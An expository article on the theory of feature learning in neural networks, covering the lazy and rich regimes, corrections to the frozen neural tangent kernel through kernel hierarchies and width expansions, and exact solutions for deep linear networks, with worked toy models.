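# Calculating how features change during training in the rich regime of neural networks

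## Features, the rich regime and what an answer would have to do

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable weights that takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns an output, such as a score for each possible label. Training changes the weights in many small steps so that the outputs move closer to the correct answers on a set of examples. Between input and output are one or more layers of hidden units, each of which computes a number from the input. These numbers are the network's features. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues describe the usual progression in image networks, from edges in the early layers to textures, then parts, then whole objects. The network learns these features during training; they are not programmed by hand.

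Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can write down the exact rule by which a network's weights change during training and can record every weight, activation and gradient. But the weights all interact, and there may be billions of them, so although training a network always reveals which features it learns, no general short calculation predicts them. Such a calculation exists for networks whose features hardly change during training. For other networks, theorists have partial methods, each of which sacrifices some realism for simplicity.

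### A two-layer network and its two kernels

The smallest network with hidden features has one hidden layer of n units. Unit i has a vector of incoming weights wᵢ and a single outgoing weight aᵢ. Its activation is hᵢ(x) = φ(wᵢ·x), where φ is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The output is

f(x) = c · Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ(x),

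where the output multiplier c is a constant that training leaves alone. It looks like a detail of bookkeeping, but it will decide how much the features change.

Suppose the network should reproduce a target function whose values at the training inputs x₁, x₂, … are y₁, y₂, …. The squared loss is L = ½ Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))². Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L fastest. If the steps shrink towards zero, the path of the weights becomes a smooth curve, the gradient flow. Writing θ for all the weights together,

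dθ/dt = −∇L = Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) ∇f(xⱼ).

The prediction at any input x changes only because the weights do, so the chain rule gives its speed as the inner product of ∇f(x) with dθ/dt:

df(x)/dt = Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)),  with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. K(x, xⱼ) determines how strongly the error on training example xⱼ changes the prediction at x. The equation is exact for any differentiable network trained by gradient flow on squared loss.

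For the two-layer network the gradients are easy to write out, and they give

K(x, x′) = c² [ Σᵢ hᵢ(x) hᵢ(x′) + (x·x′) Σᵢ aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x) φ′(wᵢ·x′) ].

The first sum comes from the outgoing weights and is the feature kernel, the inner product of the hidden activations at two inputs. The second sum comes from the incoming weights. Theorists often track the feature kernel rather than the activations because rotating the activations doesn't change it, and the outgoing weights can undo a rotation anyway.

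If K stayed fixed, the equation for the predictions would be linear, and its solution on the training set would be a sum of decaying exponentials, one for each eigenvector of the matrix K(xⱼ, xₖ). But K depends on the weights, so in general it changes during training. The equation for dK/dt contains new quantities, whose own equations contain further ones, and this sequence need not end. Series corrections to the frozen kernel keep the first few of these equations and drop the rest. This small network already contains most of the difficulty of the subject, because the predictions change at a rate set by the features, which themselves change in response to the remaining errors.

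### The lazy and the rich regime

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows that almost any differentiable model can fit its data while its weights barely move. The method starts from an output of zero, multiplies the output by a large number α, and divides the loss by α², which only rescales time. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights makes a big change in the output, so the model fits the data before the weights move far. Over a fixed training time, the weights move a distance of order 1/α, and the output stays within order 1/α of the output of the linearized model, the first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights. The linearized model has a constant gradient and therefore a constant NTK. Training that stays close to this model is in the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the hidden features change substantially while the network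 fits the data, and the linearization is no longer a good approximation.

For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues also give a number to check before training:

κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivative of f) ÷ (size of the gradient of f)².

If κ is far below one, training is lazy, but a large κ does not prove that training is not lazy. If the initial output is held at zero, multiplying the output by α divides κ by α.

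Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment from that paper that shows the difference. A student network with 200 hidden ReLU units learns to imitate a teacher network with three. The inputs are two-dimensional, so each unit's weight vector can be plotted as a point in the plane. With an output multiplier of 0.1 (on top of division by the width), the student's weights grow a lot and gather around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they barely move, although the loss still falls.

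Width has the same effect, less visibly. The natural choice is to divide the output sum Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ by √n, which keeps a sum of n random terms at order one. The output can then change by one when each of the n units changes by only 1/√n, since each change has weight 1/√n in the sum. At a width of 10,000 each unit needs to change by about one per cent, constants aside, and at infinite width no unit changes at all. This is the limit in which the NTK is exactly frozen. Dividing by n instead means that the output changes by one only if each unit changes by order one, so the features have to move even at infinite width. The learning rate has to grow in proportion to n, or training would stall. The initial output also shrinks towards zero as the network widens, but this is harmless because training quickly corrects it.

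The Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* uses the word parameterization for a rule of this sort, which takes a network of a given size to a wider or deeper one. The maximal update parameterization (μP) extends the 1/n rule to networks of any depth. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, places both limits on a single scale. He requires that the hidden activations start at order one, that a training step change the output by an amount independent of width, and that every layer contribute to the improvement. These requirements fix every choice except the size of the change in the hidden activations, which scales as n^r, with r anywhere from 0 (the NTK limit) to ½ (μP). The vector of hidden activations has a length of about √n, so its relative change scales as n^(r − ½) and vanishes with growing width for every r below ½. The first correction to the linearized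 model scales as n^(2r − 1), which also vanishes for every r below ½, so in this analysis a very wide network is lazy exactly when it is linearized.

The same scale can be set with a richness parameter γ that divides the output, so γ corresponds to 1/α and larger γ means richer training. Karkada warns that because γ has to be compared with √n, experimenters who widen the network while holding γ fixed unintentionally move training towards the lazy regime.

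These labels fit the networks people actually train only loosely. At finite width the passage from lazy to rich is gradual, and Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe it as a crossover that may sharpen into a true transition, depending on the model. The default settings of most software, known as standard parameterization, fall outside Karkada's scale, and his analysis implies that training under them must blow up at large enough width. He saw this in a convolutional network, but at practical widths only after raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports that networks under standard parameterization train stably and learn features, with best learning rates that fall roughly as 1/√n, much more slowly than infinite-width theory predicts.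 The limits are reference points for ordinary networks, and a calculation that is exact at a limit still has to be tested at finite width.

### The two-weight model

Both regimes appear in a network small enough to solve by hand. Take f(x) = a·w·x, with one incoming weight w, one outgoing weight a and no nonlinearity. Let the target be s·x, and let the training inputs have an average square of one. The loss is then ½(s − aw)², and gradient flow gives

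da/dt = w(s − aw),  dw/dt = a(s − aw).

If the two weights start equal they stay equal. Write u = aw for the slope that the network has learned so far. The product rule gives du/dt = (a² + w²)(s − u), and since a² = w² = u,

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the general equation for the predictions again. The error is s − u, and the NTK, leaving out the factor x·x′, is 2u. The only feature is w·x, and the feature kernel, with the same factor left out, is w² = u. So the kernel grows in step with the thing the network is learning. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

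u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2st)),

where u₀ is the starting value.

With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the slope u reaches one half when e^(2t) = 999, at t ≈ 3.45. If the NTK is frozen at its starting value of 0.002, the equation becomes du/dt = 0.002·(1 − u), and u reaches one half at t ≈ 346, about a hundred times too late. The actual NTK rises a thousandfold over the run, from 0.002 to 2. The error is worse for a smaller start, since cutting u₀ to a tenth adds about 1.15 to the true time but multiplies the frozen-kernel time by about ten.

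We can make a lazy version of the same network by starting at a = w = 1, so that u = 1, subtracting the initial output and multiplying by 100. The output is then 100(u − 1)·x, which is zero at the start. To reach the target slope of 1, u has to grow from 1 to 1.01, so each weight moves by half a per cent. The NTK is proportional to u, so it changes by one per cent. With the loss divided by 100², the output slope reaches one half at t ≈ 0.3456. The linearized theory, which freezes the kernel, gives 0.3466, an error of about 0.3 per cent.

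Chizat and colleagues' criterion distinguishes the two runs before training starts. For the product aw, the second derivative has size 1 and the squared gradient is 2u, so κ is about 500 for the small start and 0.005 for the rescaled one.

In a linearized model, the error decays exponentially, so learning is fastest at the start. A network with small initial weights learns slowly at first, then speeds up and levels off, because the feature has to grow before the error can have much effect on it. Under special starting conditions, linear networks with weight matrices reduce to many independent copies of the two-weight model's equation. But the two-weight model has only one feature, which can change in size but not direction because the input has only one dimension. The model therefore describes when a feature grows, but it can't address the usually harder question of which feature will dominate.

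### Measuring richness apart from accuracy

A rich network can generalize poorly, meaning that it does poorly on new inputs. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after writing the correct label into the first ten pixels of every training image. In the test images, those pixels held random labels. When they trained all the layers, the network adapted its features to the ten pixels and did poorly on the test. When they trained only the last layer, the network kept its random features, so it had to rely on the whole image and did better. The first network was richer, even though the feature it learned was not useful.

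In other cases, richness helps. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks learn to judge whether two symbols are the same or different, and they need more training data as their richness decreases. For the lazy network, the bound on the number of training symbols grows as the square of the input dimension. Chizat and colleagues found that standard convolutional image networks performed worse when trained in the lazy regime. Richness describes how a network trains, and whether it helps depends on the task.

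A measure of richness should therefore not use accuracy. The obvious candidate is the change in the NTK, but Nam and colleagues think it takes too much compute even for moderately large image networks. The change in the feature kernel takes less, but it can be large even when accuracy doesn't improve. They show this by training a network with strong weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) and a learning rate near zero. Accuracy stayed at chance, around 10%, but the similarity between the initial and final feature kernels fell from 1.0 to 0.20, which counts as very rich by that measure.

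Their own measure depends on the features' current structure, not on how much they have changed during training. A classifier with ten outputs needs at most ten independent features in its last hidden layer, however many units that layer has, and rich training tends to leave about that many. The measure, D_LR, is one minus a normalized similarity between the actual feature kernel and the kernel of an ideal minimal set that spans only the learned outputs. Zero is richest and one is laziest. In the weight-decay run, D_LR rose from 0.59 to 1.0, correctly indicating no rich learning. When they divided the targets by 0.2, 2 and 20, which should make training steadily lazier, D_LR rose from 0.049 to 0.11 to 0.56, while the kernel similarity varied between 0.04 and 0.07 with no consistent trend. In a small transformer learning arithmetic modulo 97, D_LR fell from 0.51 to 0.11 as test accuracy rose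 from 5.2% to 99.8%, long after the model had fitted its training data.

D_LR assumes that rich training ends in few features, and it needs a last hidden layer wider than the output. The two-weight model has one feature and one output, which always span the same space, so D_LR is zero in both the small-start run and the rescaled run. The change in the kernel is the better quantity for a calculation one can check exactly, though D_LR is probably more practical for a large image classifier. Chou, Le and colleagues, in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, object to using a single lazy-to-rich axis at all. They argue that networks can learn features in several distinct ways, and that the geometry of the activations shows differences that a single score hides.

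### The question, and four tests for an answer

Simon and colleagues list this problem first among the field's open directions: "What are simple, solvable models of genuinely deep, nonlinear learning?" Theorists have two well-developed solvable models, but each has only one of the two kinds of nonlinearity needed. Deep linear networks, which drop the function φ, have nonlinear training dynamics but can represent only linear functions of the input. Kernel methods, including the frozen NTK, can represent nonlinear functions, but their training dynamics are linear and their features are fixed. A few special models have both kinds of nonlinearity, but no framework unites them.

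*Want to understand the average size of hidden representations?*, a chapter of the online textbook *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* (2025), asks more narrowly for a "simple calculational framework" for studying feature evolution quantitatively in the rich regime, and allows it realistic simplifying assumptions. The chapter describes the existing frameworks for the μP limit as rather complex, and its authors know of no general proof that a deep network in that limit converges. Dandi and colleagues, who are working on their own theory, also start from the lack of a simple predictive mechanism. Researchers disagree about whether a simple one is possible.

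A theory of how features form would matter to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who take trained networks apart to find out how they compute their answers. Simon and colleagues list assumptions that this work relies on, for example that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, or that only a few features are active on any one input. A theory could predict when training leads to such structure and when it doesn't. It could also explain why a given mechanism appears, whereas reverse engineering shows only that it exists. This help may not come soon, because an interpretability researcher's feature usually has a human meaning, like "this text is in French", while a kernel is a table of inner products with no meanings attached. Simon and colleagues list connecting the two notions as another open direction.

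An answer to the question would have to pass four tests.

1. It follows few variables. A method with as many unknowns as the network has weights is just training under another name.
2. It needs no fitting to the run it predicts. The architecture, the data and the distribution of the starting weights may go in, but not measurements taken from the trained network.
3. It gives the whole training path, so that one can read off which features appear, in what order and when.
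4. It holds for more than one architecture and one type of data.

The tests overlap with the criteria Simon and colleagues set for a mature theory, which include starting from first principles, making measurable predictions and having clearly stated limits. Meeting one test can make another harder to meet. The two-weight model has a single variable and gives its full path from only s and u₀, but it describes one tiny network on one linear task. The frozen NTK assumes that the features don't change. This lets it cover almost any architecture and any data, with no fitting and with a solution for all times, though its table of kernel values grows with the square of the number of training examples.

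## Corrections to the frozen-kernel approximation

The most direct way to account for changing features is to keep the frozen NTK as a first approximation and add corrections for the kernel's slow drift. Much of the technique comes from particle physics, where theorists start with non-interacting particles and add weak interactions one order at a time.

### An endless chain of kernels

The NTK sets the speed of each prediction, and a second use of the chain rule gives the speed of the NTK. Write K₂ for the NTK, because it takes two inputs, and define

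K₃(x, x′, x″) = ∇K₂(x, x′)·∇f(x″).

Then

dK₂(x, x′)/dt = Σⱼ K₃(x, x′, xⱼ) (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)).

K₃ determines how strongly the error on training example xⱼ changes the kernel between x and x′. K₃ also depends on the weights, so its rate of change involves a kernel K₄ with four inputs, and so on without end. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (Huang and Yau, 2019) derives the whole chain for deep fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. Huang and Yau undertook this work because convolutional networks had outperformed their own frozen NTKs by 5 to 6 per cent, and the change in the kernel during training seemed the likely cause.

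The infinite list of equations must be truncated to make predictions, and truncation is accurate only if the higher kernels are small. They are small in a wide network whose output sum is divided by √n. In a two-layer network, each of the r factors of f in K_r contributes one output multiplier c, and the derivatives tie all these factors to the same hidden unit, so K_r equals c^r times a single sum over the n units. With c = 1/√n, its size is at most n^(1 − r/2), which is order 1 for the NTK and 1/n for K₄. The bound for K₃ is 1/√n, but at initialization the terms of the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves 1/n. Huang and Yau prove that the kernels have these sizes at any fixed depth, up to logarithmic factors, so the NTK changes at a rate of order 1/n. Earlier proofs bounded the change only by 1/√n, although experiments had already suggested 1/n.

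To close the equations, Huang and Yau freeze some kernel K_p at its starting value and solve for the rest. Freezing K₂ gives the frozen-NTK approximation. Apart from factors that depend on the training set, their error bound scales as (t/√n)^p, where t is the training time and n is the width, so keeping more kernels helps only while t is small compared with √n. Guaranteeing accuracy until the network has fitted N examples requires a width well above N^(7/2) with K₂ frozen, and well above N³ with K₃ frozen, which is a billion for a thousand examples. Keeping more kernels does not lower the requirement below N³, because the theorem holds only up to a time that depends on the width. The proof needs these widths, but much narrower networks may well follow the truncated equations.

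The size of the tables is a harder problem. For N examples, K₂ has N² entries, K₃ has N³ and K₄ has N⁴. With a thousand examples, K₄ has a trillion entries, far more than the number of weights in most networks.

### The truncation on the two-weight model

In the two-weight model each kernel is a single number, so the effect of truncating the kernel hierarchy is easy to see. The NTK is K₂ = 2u, where u is the learned slope. Repeated differentiation gives K₃ = 4u, K₄ = 8u and in general K_r = 2^(r−1)·u. These kernels do not shrink with order, because the model has no width to suppress them.

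It helps to use a rescaled time τ that runs fast while the error is large: dτ = (s − u)dt. The hierarchy then reads du/dτ = K₂, dK₂/dτ = K₃ and so on, and its exact solution is u = u₀e^(2τ). Freezing K_p replaces the exponential with its Taylor polynomial of degree p − 1. Integrating dt = dτ/(s − u) converts the result back to ordinary time. For s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the predicted times to reach a slope of one half are:

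| Kernel held fixed | Predicted u(τ)/u₀ | Time to reach u = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| K₂ (frozen NTK) | 1 + 2τ | 346 |
| K₃ | 1 + 2τ + 2τ² | 19.2 |
| K₄ | 1 + 2τ + 2τ² + (4/3)τ³ | 8.0 |
| K₅ | 1 + 2τ + 2τ² + (4/3)τ³ + (2/3)τ⁴ | 5.4 |
| none (exact) | e^(2τ) | 3.45 |

The first correction removes most of the error, but the prediction is still more than five times too late. A polynomial of degree eleven is accurate to within one per cent.

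The number of orders needed depends on how much the feature grows. The k-th term of the series is (2τ)^k/k!, and the terms increase until k passes 2τ, which is the logarithm of the growth factor u/u₀. If u grows from 0.001 to one half, a factor of 500, then 2τ is about 6.2 and the k = 6 term is the largest. In the lazy version of the same model, u rises by only one per cent during training, so 2τ never exceeds 0.01, and the first correction reduces the error in the half-way time from about 0.3 per cent to less than 0.001 per cent.

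Depth makes the series converge more slowly. With three equal weights and the output f(x) = a·b·w·x, the exact solution is u = u₀/(1 − u₀^(1/3)·τ)³. To be within five per cent of the true slope when that slope has grown 500-fold, the polynomial needs degree 11 in the two-weight model and degree 45 in the three-weight model.

### Counting powers of the width

*Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2019) gives a quick way to work out which terms contribute at each order in 1/n in a real network. Averaging the quantities in the hierarchy over the random starting weights gives averages of products of f and its derivatives. For Gaussian weights, each such average is a sum over all ways of pairing up the weights. Feynman diagrams, which physicists use for the same kind of sum, represent each factor of f by a dot and each pair of weights by a line. In a linear network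 with one hidden layer, every dot contributes n^(−1/2) and every closed loop contributes n.

Dyer and Gur-Ari condense the diagrams into a counting rule. Two factors are joined if they share a derivative with respect to the same weight. Joined factors form a cluster, and a factor joined to no other is its own cluster. The average of a product of m factors is at most of order n^(E + O/2 − m/2), where E and O are the numbers of clusters with an even and an odd number of factors. The average NTK has two joined factors, so the exponent is 1 − 1 = 0. The rate of change of the NTK contains a product of four factors, three of them joined and one alone. The exponent is then 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, which again gives a 1/n drift.

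The rule is a conjecture. It has been proved for linear networks, for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. It also held in every experiment on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. However, the rule gives only an upper bound on the exponent. For one average that involves a third derivative, the bound was −1, and the measured exponent was −0.98 with tanh but −2.01 with ReLU.

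Dyer and Gur-Ari arrived at the same hierarchy as Huang and Yau. K₃ and K₄ both contribute at order 1/n, while K₅ contributes only at 1/n², so a consistent first correction must keep both:

K₂(t) ≈ K₂(0) + ∫₀ᵗ dt′ Σⱼ K₃(xⱼ) eⱼ(t′) + ∫₀ᵗ dt′ ∫₀^(t′) dt″ Σⱼₖ K₄(xⱼ, xₖ) eⱼ(t′) eₖ(t″).

Every kernel here also depends on the same pair x, x′. K₃ and K₄ are held at their initial values, and eⱼ(t), the error on example j under the frozen NTK, is a sum of decaying exponentials, so the integrals have closed forms. Integrating once more gives the correction to the predictions. On two classes of MNIST digits, the average change in the NTK after 1,024 training steps scaled as 1/n with width n.

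*Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extends these diagrams from fully connected networks to networks with convolutions, skip connections (which pass a layer's input around it) and global average pooling. Few methods for calculating how features change cover so many architectures, although the power of n alone does not determine how large a correction is.

### Depth divided by width

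*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) develops the expansion into a theory of trained networks. It writes the trained network as a Taylor series in the change in the weights. At infinite width, only f and its first derivative matter. At order 1/n, the second and third derivatives also matter, and higher derivatives contribute only at order 1/n² or smaller. Over random starting weights, f and its first three derivatives have a joint distribution that is close to Gaussian, which the book computes layer by layer. It then solves the training dynamics by perturbation theory to obtain a distribution over trained networks.

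The accuracy of the expansion depends on the ratio of the depth L to the width n. Random deviations from the infinite-width values accumulate from layer to layer, so each term of the expansion is about L/n times the previous one. When L/n is close to zero, the frozen kernel is adequate. When it is small but not negligible, the first correction should be accurate. When it is well above one, two networks that differ only in their random starting weights behave so differently that no such description works. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 units has a ratio of 0.01. Greater depth brings more feature learning, but also larger differences between random starts.

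At order 1/n, the fully trained network depends on the training algorithm, as it does in practice, whereas in the infinite-width limit it doesn't. The solution excludes ReLU networks because the method expands each training step in powers of the learning rate, and the kink in the ReLU breaks that expansion. The method works for smooth substitutes such as the GELU.

Roberts and colleagues expect their expansion around the lazy infinite-width limit to agree well quantitatively with practical networks, since most of these have a small L/n. With L/n at 0.01, the corrections are of the order of one per cent, so the argument covers only networks whose features change little. A wide network whose output scaling puts it in the rich regime has the same small L/n, but its features change much more.

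The algebra was long enough to discourage use of the theory. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) shorten it in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, using diagrams that give the coefficients as well as the powers of n. Each diagram translates into a term of a recursion that computes the statistics of one layer from those of the layer before. For a GELU network, their corrected formula for the average NTK at the fourth layer closely matched the average over 100,000 randomly initialized networks at widths of about 20 and above. They also show that for ReLU the average of K₂(x, x) equals its infinite-width value at any width, but the average for two different inputs needs corrections.

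A width of 20 is very small, but the comparison uses untrained networks. Guillen and colleagues also derive recursions for the higher-derivative quantities that govern the kernel's drift, but their experiments don't track networks during training. The method so far covers fully connected networks, mostly at order 1/n, though they see no conceptual obstacle to other architectures.

### Quadratic models

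Another way to go one step beyond the linearized model is to cut off the expansion of the network function itself. A quadratic model keeps the second-order term:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ,

where δ = θ − θ₀ is the change in the weights and H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives at the start. The gradient is now ∇f(x) + H(x)δ, so it moves as the weights move, and so does the NTK. Roberts and colleagues use this as a minimal model of feature learning, because it has features that adapt to the data without any of the complications of depth. To match a real network at order L/n they have to add the third-order term as well, which contributes at the same order.

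The output of the two-weight model is the product of its weights, so the model is quadratic and the second-order expansion is exact. It gives the correct time of 3.45, even though the hierarchy of kernels for the same model never ends. The quadratic model can therefore be much more accurate than a truncated hierarchy. However, its training equations are still nonlinear, and they have as many unknowns as the network has weights unless a further simplification reduces that number.

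Quadratic models can also describe training with large steps. If the learning rate is somewhat too high for the initial kernel, a linearized model diverges. A wide network may instead go through a catapult, in which the loss rises sharply and then falls as the largest eigenvalue of the NTK shrinks. *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (2022) shows that models with a fixed second derivative H reproduce this, so a catapult does not require H to change. In both quadratic models and wide networks, the catapult occurs along the leading eigenvectors of the NTK.

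### Why the expansion fails in the rich regime

All the width expansions above rely on higher kernels that shrink as the network widens. Dividing the output by n instead of √n removes this property. In the two-layer network, c^r is then n^(−r) and the sum over units supplies a factor of n. With a learning rate proportional to n, each of the r − 1 inner products of gradients in K_r adds another factor of n, or n^(r−1) in all. The powers cancel:

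n^(−r) × n × n^(r−1) = 1.

The odd-numbered kernels start smaller because of their random signs, but the even-numbered ones soon make them grow to order one. The hierarchy therefore has the same defect at any width as in the two-weight model, and width alone does not make it safe to truncate the hierarchy at any order.

The calculation can still stop after a few orders if the training run is short enough, because the first few terms of the Taylor series are accurate at small τ. But rich training changes the features substantially before it ends, so the calculation needs many orders, each with a table N times larger than the last. Near the lazy regime, the first correction is practical to compute and estimates the error of the frozen NTK without fitting anything to the run. Theorists can also expand in 1/width around the infinite-width limit of the rich regime, but they must first solve that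 limit, in which the features already change.

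## Exact solutions for linear networks

Instead of expanding around the frozen kernel, theorists can simplify the network until its training equations have an exact solution, however far the features move. The most common simplification is to remove the activation function φ. A two-layer network then computes

f(x) = W₂W₁x,

where the matrix W₁ holds the incoming weights of the hidden units and W₂ holds their outgoing weights.

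This network can represent only linear functions of its input, but its training equations are still nonlinear. Suppose the inputs are whitened, which means that each coordinate has an average square of one and that different coordinates are uncorrelated. Let C be the input-output correlation matrix, the average of yxᵀ over the training examples. Gradient flow on the average squared loss gives

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁),  dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

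Multiplying out the brackets gives terms like W₂ᵀW₂W₁, which are cubic in the weights. Each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights, so each layer's growth affects how fast the other changes. The two-weight model is the smallest case of this coupling.

### Independent modes

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, found starting weights for which the matrix equations separate into many small ones. They begin with the singular value decomposition of C:

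C = Σₖ sₖ oₖvₖᵀ.

Each term is a mode. It pairs an input direction vₖ with an output direction oₖ, and the singular value sₖ measures how strongly the two are correlated. The vₖ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the oₖ.

Now give each mode its own direction rₖ among the hidden units, again with all the rₖ perpendicular, and start from

W₁ = Σₖ wₖ rₖvₖᵀ,  W₂ = Σₖ aₖ oₖrₖᵀ.

The product is W₂W₁ = Σₖ aₖwₖ oₖvₖᵀ, so the error matrix C − W₂W₁ is Σₖ (sₖ − aₖwₖ) oₖvₖᵀ. Multiplying it by W₂ᵀ gives dW₁/dt = Σₖ aₖ(sₖ − aₖwₖ) rₖvₖᵀ. This has the same form as W₁ itself, so the directions stay put and only the numbers wₖ change. The same happens in W₂, which leaves

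dwₖ/dt = aₖ(sₖ − aₖwₖ),  daₖ/dt = wₖ(sₖ − aₖwₖ).

These are the equations of the two-weight model, with the singular value in place of the target slope. If aₖ and wₖ start equal, their product uₖ follows the S-shaped curve and reaches half its final value at

t = ln(sₖ/u₀ − 1) / (2sₖ).

If two modes with s = 3 and s = 1 both start from u₀ = 0.001, the strong mode is half learned at t ≈ 1.33, when the weak mode has reached only 0.014. The weak mode is half learned at t ≈ 3.45. The loss, measured from its minimum, falls from 5 to a plateau near 0.5 and later drops to zero.

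The frozen NTK gets both the order and the timing of learning wrong. The initial kernel is the same for both modes, so the frozen-kernel equation predicts that both are half learned at the same time. In this example, one mode is learned before the other only because the kernel changes during training.

The feature kernel is Σₖ wₖ²(vₖ·x)(vₖ·x′), so it shows which features form. The input direction most strongly correlated with the output dominates first, followed by the others in order of correlation strength. If the network has fewer hidden units than modes, it learns only the strongest ones. The loss has other stationary points, where the network has learned a different selection of modes, but they are all saddles, so gradient flow can slow down near one without getting permanently trapped.

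Saxe and colleagues tested the curves on 32 perpendicular inputs, each paired with 1,000 output values generated from a binary tree, so that inputs on neighbouring branches had similar outputs. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely, with some delay, even though their weights were not aligned with the modes. A network with tanh units also came close, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

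### More layers and correlated inputs

With D weight matrices and the same kind of aligned start, each mode obeys

du/dt = D · u^(2 − 2/D) · (s − u).

For D = 2, this is the two-layer equation. For D = 3 and u₀ = 0.001, the modes with s = 3 and s = 1 reach their halfway points at times of about 3.1 and 9.1. These times depend much more on the starting value u₀ than they would in a two-layer network, and cutting u₀ to a tenth roughly doubles them.

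Very deep networks need smaller learning rates, roughly in proportion to 1/D, where D is the depth. Saxe and colleagues show that the number of training steps nevertheless remains finite as depth grows, if the learning rate is optimal for each depth. They trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, all from aligned initial weights, and the learning time levelled off as predicted. But the delay relative to a shallow network is short only if the modes don't start too small. Their formulas imply that with s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, an infinitely deep network takes about 73 times as long as a two-layer one to get within 0.001 of the target.

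Without whitened inputs, the modes still stay independent if the directions vₖ are also the principal components of the inputs. For inputs with average square d along vₖ, the equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − d·u). The early growth rate is still 2s, but the final value is s/d. Saxe and colleagues found that this condition held approximately on MNIST. If the principal components point in other directions, the modes interact, and the spectrum of C alone no longer determines the order of learning.

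### Starts that are not aligned

The separation into modes requires initial weights that already point in the right directions, which is a strong assumption for a theory of feature learning. For two layers, a change of variables removes this assumption. Stacking W₁ᵀ on top of W₂ gives a tall matrix Q, and the new variable to track during training is M = QQᵀ. Its blocks are W₂W₁ and its transpose, which give the network's output; W₁ᵀW₁, which gives the feature kernel; and W₂W₂ᵀ, which is also needed to compute the NTK.

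Fukumizu (1998) and later Braun and colleagues (2022) solved the equation for M when the two layers have equal scale at the start, in the sense that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extend the solution to starts with

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI,

where I is the identity matrix and the number λ measures the imbalance between the layers. Gradient flow leaves this difference unchanged. With whitened inputs, M then obeys a matrix Riccati equation, an equation whose right-hand side is quadratic in the unknown matrix:

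dM/dt = FM + MF − M².

The fixed matrix F has C and Cᵀ in its off-diagonal blocks and −λ/2 and +λ/2 along its diagonal. For the two-weight model with equal weights, the equation reduces to du/dt = 2su − 2u², so it is a matrix version of the same S-shaped growth. Its solution is

M(t) = e^(Ft) Q₀ [I + Q₀ᵀ (∫₀ᵗ e^(2Fτ) dτ) Q₀]⁻¹ Q₀ᵀ e^(Ft).

The outer factors describe exponential growth along the eigenvectors of F, fastest for the modes with the largest singular values. The inverse in the middle stops the growth once M is large. The formula does not require Q₀ to be aligned with the modes, so it also covers features that rotate during training.

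The formula gives the state at any time without computing the earlier states, but it doesn't reduce the number of variables. Dominé and colleagues assume that the number of hidden units equals the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. Under their assumptions, M has at least as many independent entries as the network has weights. Training preserves the condition on the layers, so the formula still applies when the network starts a new task with the weights it learned on the previous one. They use this to calculate how a network learns a sequence of tasks, or a task whose correct answers change halfway through training.

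### Unequal layers

The imbalance λ also affects how rich training is. In the two-weight model, a² − w² = λ stays constant. The speed of learning depends on a² + w², and since (a² + w²)² = (a² − w²)² + 4a²w²,

du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) · (s − u).

The square root is the NTK, which reduces to the earlier 2u when λ is zero. If λ is much larger than 2s, the kernel hardly changes, even when the output starts close to zero. For s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001:

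| Imbalance λ | NTK at the start | NTK at the end | Time to reach u = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 0.069 |

A small initial output doesn't guarantee rich training. Dominé and colleagues credit earlier work, including Kunin and colleagues' *Get rich quick* (2024), with showing that differences between layers can make training lazy even at a small initial scale. The earlier exact solutions with unequal layers covered only networks with a single output.

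How much the features change also depends on which layer has the larger weight. With an imbalance of size 10 and a large incoming weight w, the feature kernel w² changes by about one per cent, and training is lazy by either measure. With a large outgoing weight a instead, the NTK changes by only two per cent, but w² grows about a millionfold from its tiny starting value, so training is lazy as measured by the NTK but rich as measured by the feature kernel. The two kernels usually change together, but the exact solution shows that one can change greatly while the other barely changes.

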